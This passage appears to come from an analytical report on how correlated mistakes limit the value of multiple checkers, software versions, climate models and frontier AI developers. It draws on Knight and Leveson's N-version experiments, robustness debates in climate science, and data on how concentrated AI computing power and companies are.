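Some ways of preserving variety that work in simulations would be bad policy. Journals could publish more slowly and scientists could hold fewer conferences, but this would delay progress on easy questions as well as hard ones. Scientists could also hold to their views more stubbornly, but few would knowingly reason badly to help their community, and too much stubbornness can split a field into camps that never agree. Companies can also exploit disagreement. For example, tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

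Secrecy has similar drawbacks. In one variant of Zollman's model, a small group reads everyone else's results but keeps its own private, as companies often do. The other researchers then have less evidence, so they test a wider range of options for longer. The secretive group benefits from this wider testing, but the researchers who share may end up with the worse theory. This is a reason to require companies to publish more of their results.

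A better approach is to keep groups apart for a limited time. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project separately produced images of a black hole, using different methods, before they compared results. Mistakes could not spread between the teams, and the similarity of their images made the project's researchers more confident in them. Funders can also preserve variety by supporting some researchers who work on less popular approaches, so that nobody needs to hide or misjudge evidence.

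### A few developers who watch one another

Zollman's model gives most cause for concern when a field is small and its members follow one another closely. Suppose one AI company tries a new safety method and publishes disappointing results. If the others drop the method too, nobody will produce the evidence that might have shown that it works. This is most likely when the benefit is small or hard to measure, as with a training method that makes a rare failure slightly less common.

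Fast communication is better for faults that people can easily confirm once they know where to look. If OpenAI's news had reached Anthropic more slowly, the flaw at Irregular would probably just have gone unnoticed for longer. Such a warning leads people to collect more evidence, whereas a discouraging result about a method may lead them to stop collecting it.

Fazelpour and colleagues' basic AI also works much like an industry in which every company copies the leader's technical methods. Their results suggest that copying can speed up progress at first but lead to worse methods later, especially among capable companies that could have explored on their own.

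We cannot determine from these models how many developers a field needs. The percentages depend on the success rates and group sizes that the modellers chose, and Zollman acknowledges that many predictions about how networks affect groups remain untested. The simulated researchers also either report their results honestly or keep them secret, and they do not compete for customers.

Zollman's model also leaves out Palmer's kind of mistake. His doctors go wrong through bad luck, which more patients would eventually correct. Palmer used a stain that did not show the bacteria well, and examining another thousand patients with it would only have made him more certain. If AI developers all rely on the same faulty test, they won't find the fault by repeating the test or by changing how widely they share their results.

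## How much is another checker worth when checkers make the same mistakes?

A second doctor who used Palmer's stain would probably have repeated his mistake. Checkers often share only some of their mistakes, and a simple calculation shows how much this overlap reduces the value of adding another checker.

Suppose five people check an AI system and each misses 20% of its flaws. If their misses are independent, all five overlook a given flaw with probability 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,000 times. Now suppose that 10% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all five share, perhaps because they all use the same test. For each person's total to stay at 20%, each must miss one in nine of the other flaws. All five then overlook a flaw with probability

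0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵,

which is almost exactly one in ten. Nobody has become less careful, but a flaw is now about 300 times as likely to escape everyone.

| Checkers | All miss it (independent) | All miss it (shared blind spot) | Majority misses it (independent) | Majority misses it (shared blind spot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
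| 11 | 0.000002% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 10.0% |

With the blind spot, a second checker still cuts the chance that everyone misses a flaw from 20% to 11%, but additional checkers barely lower it further.

### The effective number of checkers

Statisticians sometimes convert a group of similar sources into an effective number, meaning the number of independent sources that would be equally informative. Suppose n people each estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice. Their estimates all have variance σ², and any two have correlation r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the group's average is

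[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0.2, five people are worth 2.8 independent ones, and twenty are worth 4.2. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so when r is 0.2, even a thousand people are worth no more than five independent ones. If r is 0.5, the limit is two. Beyond a certain size, a group gains more from making its members less alike than from adding members. Climate scientists face the same problem when they count models that share code.

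The formula describes averages, and it can overstate how well a group finds flaws. In the blind-spot example, the correlation between any two checkers is 0.44, so the five are worth 1.8 independent checkers. If they performed like 1.8 independent checkers, about 5.5% of flaws would get past all five, but 10% do.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published what people now call the jury theorem. If jurors err independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger jury does worse.

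A group doesn't need to vote if one person can demonstrate the flaw. At Irregular, anyone who checked the network settings could have shown the others that the machines were online. The theorem matters more for questions that nobody can settle directly, such as whether a model is safe enough to release.

The theorem no longer holds when jurors share a blind spot, even though each juror is still right 80% of the time. In the last column of the table, the majority's error rate stops falling at 10%. Even if each juror is usually right, most jurors may be wrong on some questions, and on those questions a bigger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

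### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers install spares to protect machines against worn-out parts, and in the 1970s some of them proposed a similar approach for software. In multi-version programming, also called N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. Hardware parts often wear out independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) cautions that it does not immediately follow that design faults are independent too.

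The first experiment designed to test whether such programs fail independently appeared in 1986. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program. The program, part of a simplified missile defence system, had to check a set of radar points against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 tests, so that a common set would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

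Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so attending the same classes cannot explain them.

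Voting still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from these data that a vote among three programs failed 19 times less often, on average, than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, voting would have reduced failures by a factor of about 650. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use voting but would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of about 34.

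### The dispute with Avizienis

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop multi-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They said the students who wrote the programs had worked casually, tested too little and solved a problem too small to allow much variety. Avizienis conjectured that his own stricter method would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He also pointed to a UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare.

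Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification dictated so much of the design that the programmers had little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had analysed 20 further programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

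Later evidence partly supports both positions. Bishop (1995) reports in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the UCLA experiment found only two common faults among 93. In a later experiment that used a revised version of Avizienis's method, groups of three programs failed about 13 times less often than single programs. In NASA's experiment, where programmers had often misunderstood the specification or the problem in the same way, groups of three failed only about four times less often. A disciplined process can therefore prevent many shared mistakes. But Bishop, who thought the method an important advance, still concluded that nobody can assume design faults will cause independent failures.

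Testing does not reliably remove shared mistakes either. In one early experiment on software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but 10 of those 12 were among the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the individual slips but few of the common misunderstandings. Knight and Leveson suggest this is because people who design tests are likely to make the same errors as the programmers.

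### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors have never met. Define the difficulty of an input, d, as the share of all suitable programmers whose programs would fail on it. If we pick two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on that input with probability d². Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of d², which equals

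(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. Two randomly chosen programs therefore fail independently only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard.

Suppose that programs fail on 90% of inputs with probability 0.01 and on the other 10% with probability 0.5. The average failure rate is 0.059, so independent programs would fail together with probability 0.059², or 0.0035. The actual probability is

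0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025,

which is seven times as high. If we learn that one program has failed, there is an 85% chance that the input was a hard one, so the chance that the other program fails as well rises from 6% to 43%.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on larger groups. In an example with an average failure rate of 0.0002, voting among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold, but would have reduced them more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs had failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough with independent failures. In another example, every program worked perfectly except on a small set of inputs that 60% of programmers would get wrong. Adding programs to the vote then made the system worse, although each program was highly reliable overall. Because difficulty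 varies so much between inputs, they doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the problem.

Programs can fail on the same inputs for reasons that have little to do with human misunderstanding. Bishop describes programs that raise an alarm if any one of several conditions is true. When one condition is true, the alarm sounds even if the program has miscalculated the others. These errors show up only when no condition is true, so unrelated faults in two programs tend to surface on the same inputs. The missile problem has many steps of this kind, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case for this effect.

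The same mathematics applies to people who look for flaws in AI systems, as long as some flaws are harder to find than others. Two red teams with separate staff, offices and funding can both find the obvious flaws and miss the same subtle ones. Separation keeps them from copying each other's mistakes, but it does not make subtle flaws easier to find.

### Using different methods on purpose

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) by letting the teams use different methods. An input that is hard with method A may be easy with method B. If one program comes from each method, the chance of a joint failure is

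(average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Two programs can then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Take the earlier example again, but suppose that the hard 10% of inputs for method A are different from the hard 10% for method B. Each program still fails 5.9% of the time. Both now fail together with probability

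0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0011,

which is about a third of the independent rate and less than a twentieth of the rate for two programs made with the same method.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this "forced diversity", because someone requires the teams to work differently instead of hoping they will. A mixed pair can never fail together more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair. It may still do worse than a pair from the better method, so a bad method is not worth adding just because it is different.

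Bishop reports that some failures offset each other in nuclear reactor protection software written by teams in England, Norway and Finland. In some pairs of faults, one program could err only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0, so the two were never wrong at the same time. Superficial differences, such as the choice of programming language, help much less. Across the experiments Bishop reviewed, that choice had little connection with how often programmers made the same mistakes.

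It is also hard to confirm that a choice of methods has worked. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. Even for a modest target of less than one failure in 10,000 uses, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) calculate in *Modelling software design diversity* that an engineer needs about 46,000 consecutive trials without a failure to be 99% confident that the system meets it.

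### When AI writes the programs

AI has made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and two studies from 2026 examined whether those versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI systems that write and test code. They asked 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for a version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

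Over a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Comparing this roughly fourfold excess with the tenfold excess among the students is misleading, because one program failed 10,469 times and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Without that program, only about 30 would be expected, while the programs in each language failed together on 419 inputs by themselves.

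Many of the programs made the same mistake in geometry. They needed the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points are nearly in a line. The 21 programs that ever failed form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121, the two programs came from different coding tools.

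Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this improvement came from outvoting the one very bad program, since the other 47 failed only about 173 times on average. No group of three failed more than 419 times, so voting protected well against an unusually bad program. But it could not correct the geometrical mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

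Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed basic tests. The remaining programs had an average reliability of 0.88, where a program counted as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. Voting among three programs raised this to 0.90, and voting among five to 0.91.

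Nogueira and colleagues then compared these gains with what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently.

| What the programs in a group had in common | Share of the independent gain, three programs | Share of the independent gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| All groups together | 0.43 | 0.44 |

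Changing the model helped more than changing the language or the prompt, and groups that mixed models achieved 0.44 of the independent gain. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 with five programs. Failures also coincided more on unusual inputs, such as those of the maximum permitted size, where a second opinion would be most useful.

Even failures that looked different often had a common source. On one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them made the same error of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

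These results probably do not give precise figures for today's best models. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, and Ron and colleagues used a single specification and generated one program for each combination of model, tool and language. Nogueira and colleagues' baseline also treats the tests within each category of a problem as equally hard, so some of the missing gain reflects the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described rather than any special similarity between models. Someone relying on the vote misses that gain whatever the cause. Both studies are also about writing code, so benchmark studies of shared errors give more direct evidence on whether models answer questions wrongly in the same way.

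### Several checkers or one better checker

Money spent on a second checker could instead improve the first. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone. Adding a weaker model to the vote made the result slightly worse.

The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several ordinary programs were a better investment than one excellent program, and that their advantage would grow as programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested this in their 2000 paper. When they removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one by one, to imitate a better development process, the benefit of voting did tend to grow. But in NASA's data, the benefit ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold across six operating conditions, and it tended to be smallest where single programs were most reliable. Nobody can tell in advance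 which pattern a new field will follow.

Keeping checkers apart can also cause errors. Airbus used separately written software in several aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review, Boeing would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, which was an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements. An AI company that isolates its testers from its developers may face the same trade-off, because the testers could lose information they need to recognise a fault.

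Companies can get more from a second checker if they investigate disagreements instead of taking a vote. In a later study of the reactor software, researchers ran three programs on the same inputs, examined all three whenever their outputs differed, and found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments, which counted a fault as found only if a majority of the programs was right, detected 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks the procedures partly explain the difference, because two programs with the same fault can outvote a correct one. A single dissenter can still prompt an investigation, but a mistake that every checker makes produces no disagreement to investigate.

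## What have climate scientists learned about agreement between related models?

Climate scientists have argued for decades about how much to trust agreement between models that may share mistakes. Dozens of computer models project the climate of the coming century, and people need the projections before anyone can see which are right. Many of the models were built with some of the same code, simplifications and staff.

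### Levins's independent lies

In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins proposed a way to learn from models known to be false. A model of predators and prey may assume, for example, that prey never take cover. If the model gives a striking result, biologists cannot tell whether it comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," suggested building several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. A result that appears in all of the models probably does not depend on any single simplification, and philosophers call such a result robust.

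The philosopher William Wimsatt supported this idea with the same calculation that applies to independent checkers. The more methods we use, the less likely they are to all mislead us.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models in Levins's method cannot be independent, because they must share an assumption. If that assumption produces the result and is wrong, all the models share the error. They also complained that comparing models involves no data, so it cannot confirm anything about nature. Levins replied that biologists have evidence for the shared assumption and for many of the varying ones. Michael Weisberg, in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), likewise argues that robust results have some confirmation even without direct evidence for them.

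### Agreement that rules out a rival explanation

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, concedes that the methods scientists compare are often far from independent, but he thinks their agreement can still count as evidence. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains moving about in water. Brown first suspected that the pollen's unusual shape caused the motion, so he tried pollen from other plants. He then tested whether the motion came from a vital force by using powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. The grains moved in both tests. Brown's experiments were alike in most respects, but each changed the one thing a rival explanation depended on.

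For Schupbach, a new result therefore supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis leads us to expect it and a surviving rival leads us to expect the opposite. Suppose that a climate model projects drought in some region. We give equal odds to two explanations: the drought will really happen, or the projection is an artefact of how the model handles clouds. A second model, which handles clouds differently, also projects drought. If it would do so with probability 0.9 when the drought is real and 0.3 when the first projection was an artefact, the probability of a real drought rises from 0.5 to

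0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75.

If the second model handles clouds the same way as the first, it might project drought with probability 0.9 whether or not a drought is coming. The probability of a real drought then stays at 0.5 even after the second model projects one.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account of Brown's experiments but doubts that it applies to most groups of models. Harris argues that a future drought cannot by itself explain why two models predict one. The explanation must be that the drought will happen and that both models are reliable guides to it, for reasons other than luck. Suppose the models make contradictory assumptions about clouds. If the difference matters, at most one model can be reliable, so the explanation fails. If it doesn't matter, the models were bound to agree, and their agreement tells us nothing new.

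Harris concludes that agreement can still be informative. She imagines a detective in a room where exactly one person witnessed a murder and the rest can only guess. The detective knows that they cannot all be reliable, but each person who independently names the same suspect makes it more likely that the witness would name him too. With five people, four equally likely suspects and random guesses, each matching answer raises the probability that the suspect is guilty by 15 percentage points, from 25% before anyone speaks to 100% after all five have. In a second room, everyone has agreed beforehand to give the same answer, so the detective learns nothing from asking a second person. Climate scientists often do not know which of these situations they are in, and to find out they have to examine how their models came to agree.

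### How climate models become related

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of cells and calculates how heat, air, water and radiation move between them. The cells are typically 100 to 300 kilometres wide, according to *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2015). Clouds are much smaller than a cell, so modellers estimate their combined effect with a simplified scheme called a parameterisation. Observations are too sparse to settle which scheme is best.

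Modelling groups submit their results to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) stress that nobody designed this collection to cover the range of reasonable models. It contains the results that groups with the resources and interest chose to submit, and those groups borrow one another's ideas, parameterisations and sometimes code.

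Agreement within the collection still affects what scientists report. Lloyd cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 whose authors drew confidence from agreement between models. Power (2012) follows a convention from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Maps of future rainfall are shaded only where at least 66% of the models agree on whether rainfall will increase or decrease, and dotted where at least 90% of 24 models agree. A few near-copies of one model could push a region over either threshold.

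### Family trees

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, looked for relationships between climate models using only the models' outputs. They compared control simulations, which leave out human influences such as rising greenhouse gases, by measuring how much the models differed in their patterns of surface temperature or rainfall. They then used hierarchical clustering to build a tree, grouping the most similar models first and merging those groups step by step. The tree reflected much of the models' history. Models from the same institution were close together, as were models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of a single model.

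Two years later, *Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) examined the project's fifth round. Most of the new models were strongly tied to their predecessors, and some also used ideas and code from other models. But the new models also matched observations better than the old ones, and the least accurate had disappeared. Models can therefore resemble one another because they inherited the same faults or because they have all become more accurate, and a tree based on outputs cannot distinguish between these causes.

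Other researchers looked instead at how the models were built. Julien Boé compared the version numbers of their atmosphere, ocean, land and sea-ice components. Abramowitz and colleagues report that he found sharing even one component made two models' results measurably more alike. In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) used published descriptions to reconstruct the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. They identified 12 main families, whose members often had similar climate properties.

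These families affected estimates of how much the planet will warm in response to carbon dioxide. Several models in CMIP's sixth round predicted much more warming than the IPCC had estimated from several kinds of evidence. When Kuma and colleagues adjusted for shared ancestry, part of the difference between the fifth and sixth rounds disappeared, so some of the apparent change in predictions came from how many models each family had contributed.

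Models within a family differ from one another, and the 12 families have some things in common, so they can't be counted as 12 independent models. No single effective number would fit every purpose either, because dependence varies with the question, as Abramowitz and colleagues point out. Two models with the same ocean component and different cloud schemes may be near-duplicates for one variable and largely independent for another.

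### How much agreement to expect

Even independent models should agree about well-understood physics, so a dozen models that use the same standard equations for moving fluids are not repeating a mistake. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore want independence only where observations leave room for different approaches. One way to look for independence is to compare the models' errors (their departures from observations) instead of their outputs.

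Researchers then need a null model, a statistical baseline for how much agreement to expect from independent sources. The obvious baseline for errors is a correlation of zero, but it can be wrong. The real climate varies at random from year to year, and so does each simulation. Let e₀ be the random variation in the observed record, and e₁ and e₂ the variation in two simulations that are otherwise perfect. The models' errors are then

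e₁ − e₀ and e₂ − e₀.

If the random variations in the two models and in the observed weather are independent and each has variance σ², each model's error has variance 2σ² and the two errors have covariance σ². Their correlation is σ²/2σ², or 0.5. Two flawless, unrelated models would therefore appear to make similar errors because researchers compared both with the same observed weather. Over long periods, the random variation mostly averages out and the remaining errors come mainly from the models' faults, so zero is a more sensible baseline for the correlation.

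### Giving near-duplicates less weight

Suppose that four models project warming of 4, 4, 4 and 2 degrees. Their average is 3.5. If the first three are practically the same model, each should count about a third as much as the fourth, which lowers the average to 3. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, in *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble*, developed a scheme for reducing the influence of near-duplicates. The scheme also considers how closely each model matches observations, since two models may be similar because both are right.

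Abramowitz and colleagues cite work by Nadja Herger in which models selected for performance, without regard to dependence, sometimes gave a worse average than models picked at random. This is likely because closely related models tend to score well together, so selecting the top scorers leaves out other approaches.

For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend taking one model from each institution, a rule they call "institutional democracy". They also recommend removing near-copies submitted by different institutions, and allow a second model from the same institution if it is really different. In CMIP's fifth round, this worked about as well as more elaborate methods. The rule may fail in future because institutions increasingly copy or jointly develop whole models.

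Any weighting scheme can fit the past and still predict the future badly, so Abramowitz and colleagues insist on testing it with data not used to choose the weights. Good observations often cover 60 years or less, so researchers also treat one model as the real Earth, fit the weights to its simulated past, and check whether they improve predictions of its simulated future. In one such test, Herger's team selected models for how well they matched average temperatures between 1956 and 2013, and the selection also worked well for the rest of the century. When the team selected for the temperature trend instead, the improvement did not last.

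This kind of test has the same weakness as acceptance tests for software. If all the models share a fault, the one standing in for the Earth has it too, so the test cannot reveal it.

### Parker and Lloyd on what agreement proves

In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) considered three conclusions one might draw when models agree on a prediction: that it is probably true, that it deserves much more confidence, or that the evidence for it is more secure. She found that agreement among the climate models of the time did not justify any of them.

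To show that the prediction is probably true, scientists would need reason to think that at least one of the models is right about it. Nobody designed the collection of models, so they can't find that reason in how it was put together. To show that agreement should substantially raise confidence in the prediction, they would need to argue that the models are much more likely to agree if it is true than if it is false. Shared faults weaken that argument, as they did in the drought example. Evidence is more secure if it would still hold when one of the assumptions behind it failed, but a second model provides no backup for an assumption it shares with the first.

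Parker limits her conclusion to the arguments she examined and does not claim that the predictions are wrong. Corey Dethier describes her view as the apparent consensus among philosophers. However, he blames the reliance on agreement rather than the models themselves, and he expects other ways of using the models to be more informative.

Lloyd is more favourable, partly because she is mainly interested in explaining past warming. She discusses 14 models that include greenhouse gases. The average of their 58 simulations of the twentieth century closely matched the observed warming of about 0.8 degrees. Another five models included only natural influences, such as volcanoes. Their 19 simulations were too cool, but they also agreed with one another, so scientists could not have known from agreement alone which group to believe.

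Her case for the first group therefore rests on evidence as well as agreement. Laboratory experiments going back to John Tyndall in the nineteenth century support the warming effect of greenhouse gases, which all 14 models include. Separate observations support many of the cloud and ocean schemes on which the models differ. The models also reproduce the pattern of temperature change from the ground to above the stratosphere, which a change in the sun would not have caused. Because models with many different schemes reproduce this pattern, scientists have reason to think that the greenhouse effect explains the match, rather than some detail of a cloud scheme. Aki Lehtinen similarly argues that robustness can strengthen a result's indirect links to evidence without making the result highly probable.

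A good match with the past can still mislead. Abramowitz and colleagues warn that a flawed scheme may improve a model's score by offsetting another flaw, and that two models can simulate today's climate equally well but respond very differently to more carbon dioxide. Lloyd's argument is therefore stronger on the causes of past warming than on the amount of future warming, which was Parker's concern.

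### From climate models to AI models

Schupbach's test applies to AI. Suppose two AI models both answer that a combination of drugs is safe. The answer may be right, or both models may have learned the same mistake from the web. A third model trained on much the same web pages cannot rule out a shared mistake, but a search of clinical trial records might.

Researchers can also build family trees of AI models whose origins are secret, since Masson and Knutti's method needs only outputs. They would still have to allow for accurate models agreeing whether or not they are related. AI researchers have an advantage in doing this because they can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers, while climate scientists can test their models only against one Earth with a short record. The advantage shrinks if the answers have leaked into the training data.

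Tracing ancestry through documents is much harder for frontier AI models than for climate models. Abramowitz and colleagues criticise climate modellers for publishing too little about their source code and how they adjust their models to fit observations, but Kuma and colleagues still reconstructed 167 model histories from the literature. Most frontier developers don't disclose enough about their data and training for anyone to do the same. Choosing one model from each company is also a less reliable way to get independent models than choosing one from each climate institution, because a company can train its model on a rival's outputs without outsiders knowing.

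Lloyd's argument is the hardest to apply to AI. Climate modellers can identify the physics their models share, cite experiments that support it and replace one cloud scheme with another. AI developers set a model's weights by training and cannot divide the result into a well-tested core and optional assumptions, each with its own evidence. If several AI models agree that a new system is safe to release, nobody can yet trace that agreement to a shared principle that experiments have confirmed separately.

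## How few organisations build frontier models, and what do they share?

About four companies were building frontier models in May 2026 by a strict definition, and at least eight by a looser one. They get their computing power from a few suppliers, train on much of the same data and hire one another's staff. They publish little about how they build their models, so outsiders know only part of what the models have in common.

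### How many developers there are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single score for each model. At the end of May 2026, OpenAI had the highest score, but Anthropic, Google and Meta each had a model that beat the best score of four months earlier. Counting companies up to a year behind, as Brundage and colleagues do, adds xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and at least three Chinese companies.

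| Test of a frontier developer | Who passes |
|---|---|
| Matches the best model of four months earlier (May 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Matches the best model of a year earlier (May 2026) | The same four, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai |
| Is probably among the five with the most computing power (December 2025) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| Produced a "notable" model (2025) | At least 20 organisations, including universities |

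The scores are uncertain by several points, and xAI passes the one-year test by only a fraction of a point, so the count could easily be off by one or two.

The last row comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. American organisations produced 50 and Chinese ones 30. A model can be notable because researchers cite it often, so many of the 95 were never at the frontier.

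Other definitions set a fixed threshold of training computation, such as 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed that threshold by 2030. A count based on a fixed threshold can therefore rise quickly even if the same few companies remain the leaders.

Counting by money raised would add several new laboratories. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, both founded by former leaders of OpenAI, each raised about $2 billion in 2025. Neither is among the five developers with the most computing power.

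### What it costs to reach the frontier

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch AI's estimates, puts the cost of the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

These figures leave out most of the cost of developing a model. Before the final run, a developer pays for experiments, artificial training data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, less than 10% of it on the final runs of models it released. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they went public.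 Over roughly comparable periods, MiniMax spent $141 million, about 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final runs.

A company that learns from the leaders which ideas work can skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. If they are right that copying is cheaper, the easiest way for a new developer to join the field is to copy the leaders, which also adds the least variety.

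Spending by the leading developers has grown very quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must do before it can sell shares to the public. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) takes its figure from that filing, while Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two presumably counted different obligations. On either figure, a newcomer with $2 billion could not match Anthropic's spending for long.

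### Who owns the computers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest developers were using in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI.

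OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this equipment and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Rivals also rent from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another. Stanford HAI found that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

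If one chip supplier failed or refused to sell, several developers could have to stop work at the same time, and the field would lose their checks on one another. Running on the same chips is unlikely, however, to make two models learn the same falsehood.

However, Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five largest developers were probably using less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. If their combined share started at 20% and kept growing by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years.

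### How far open-weight and academic groups trail

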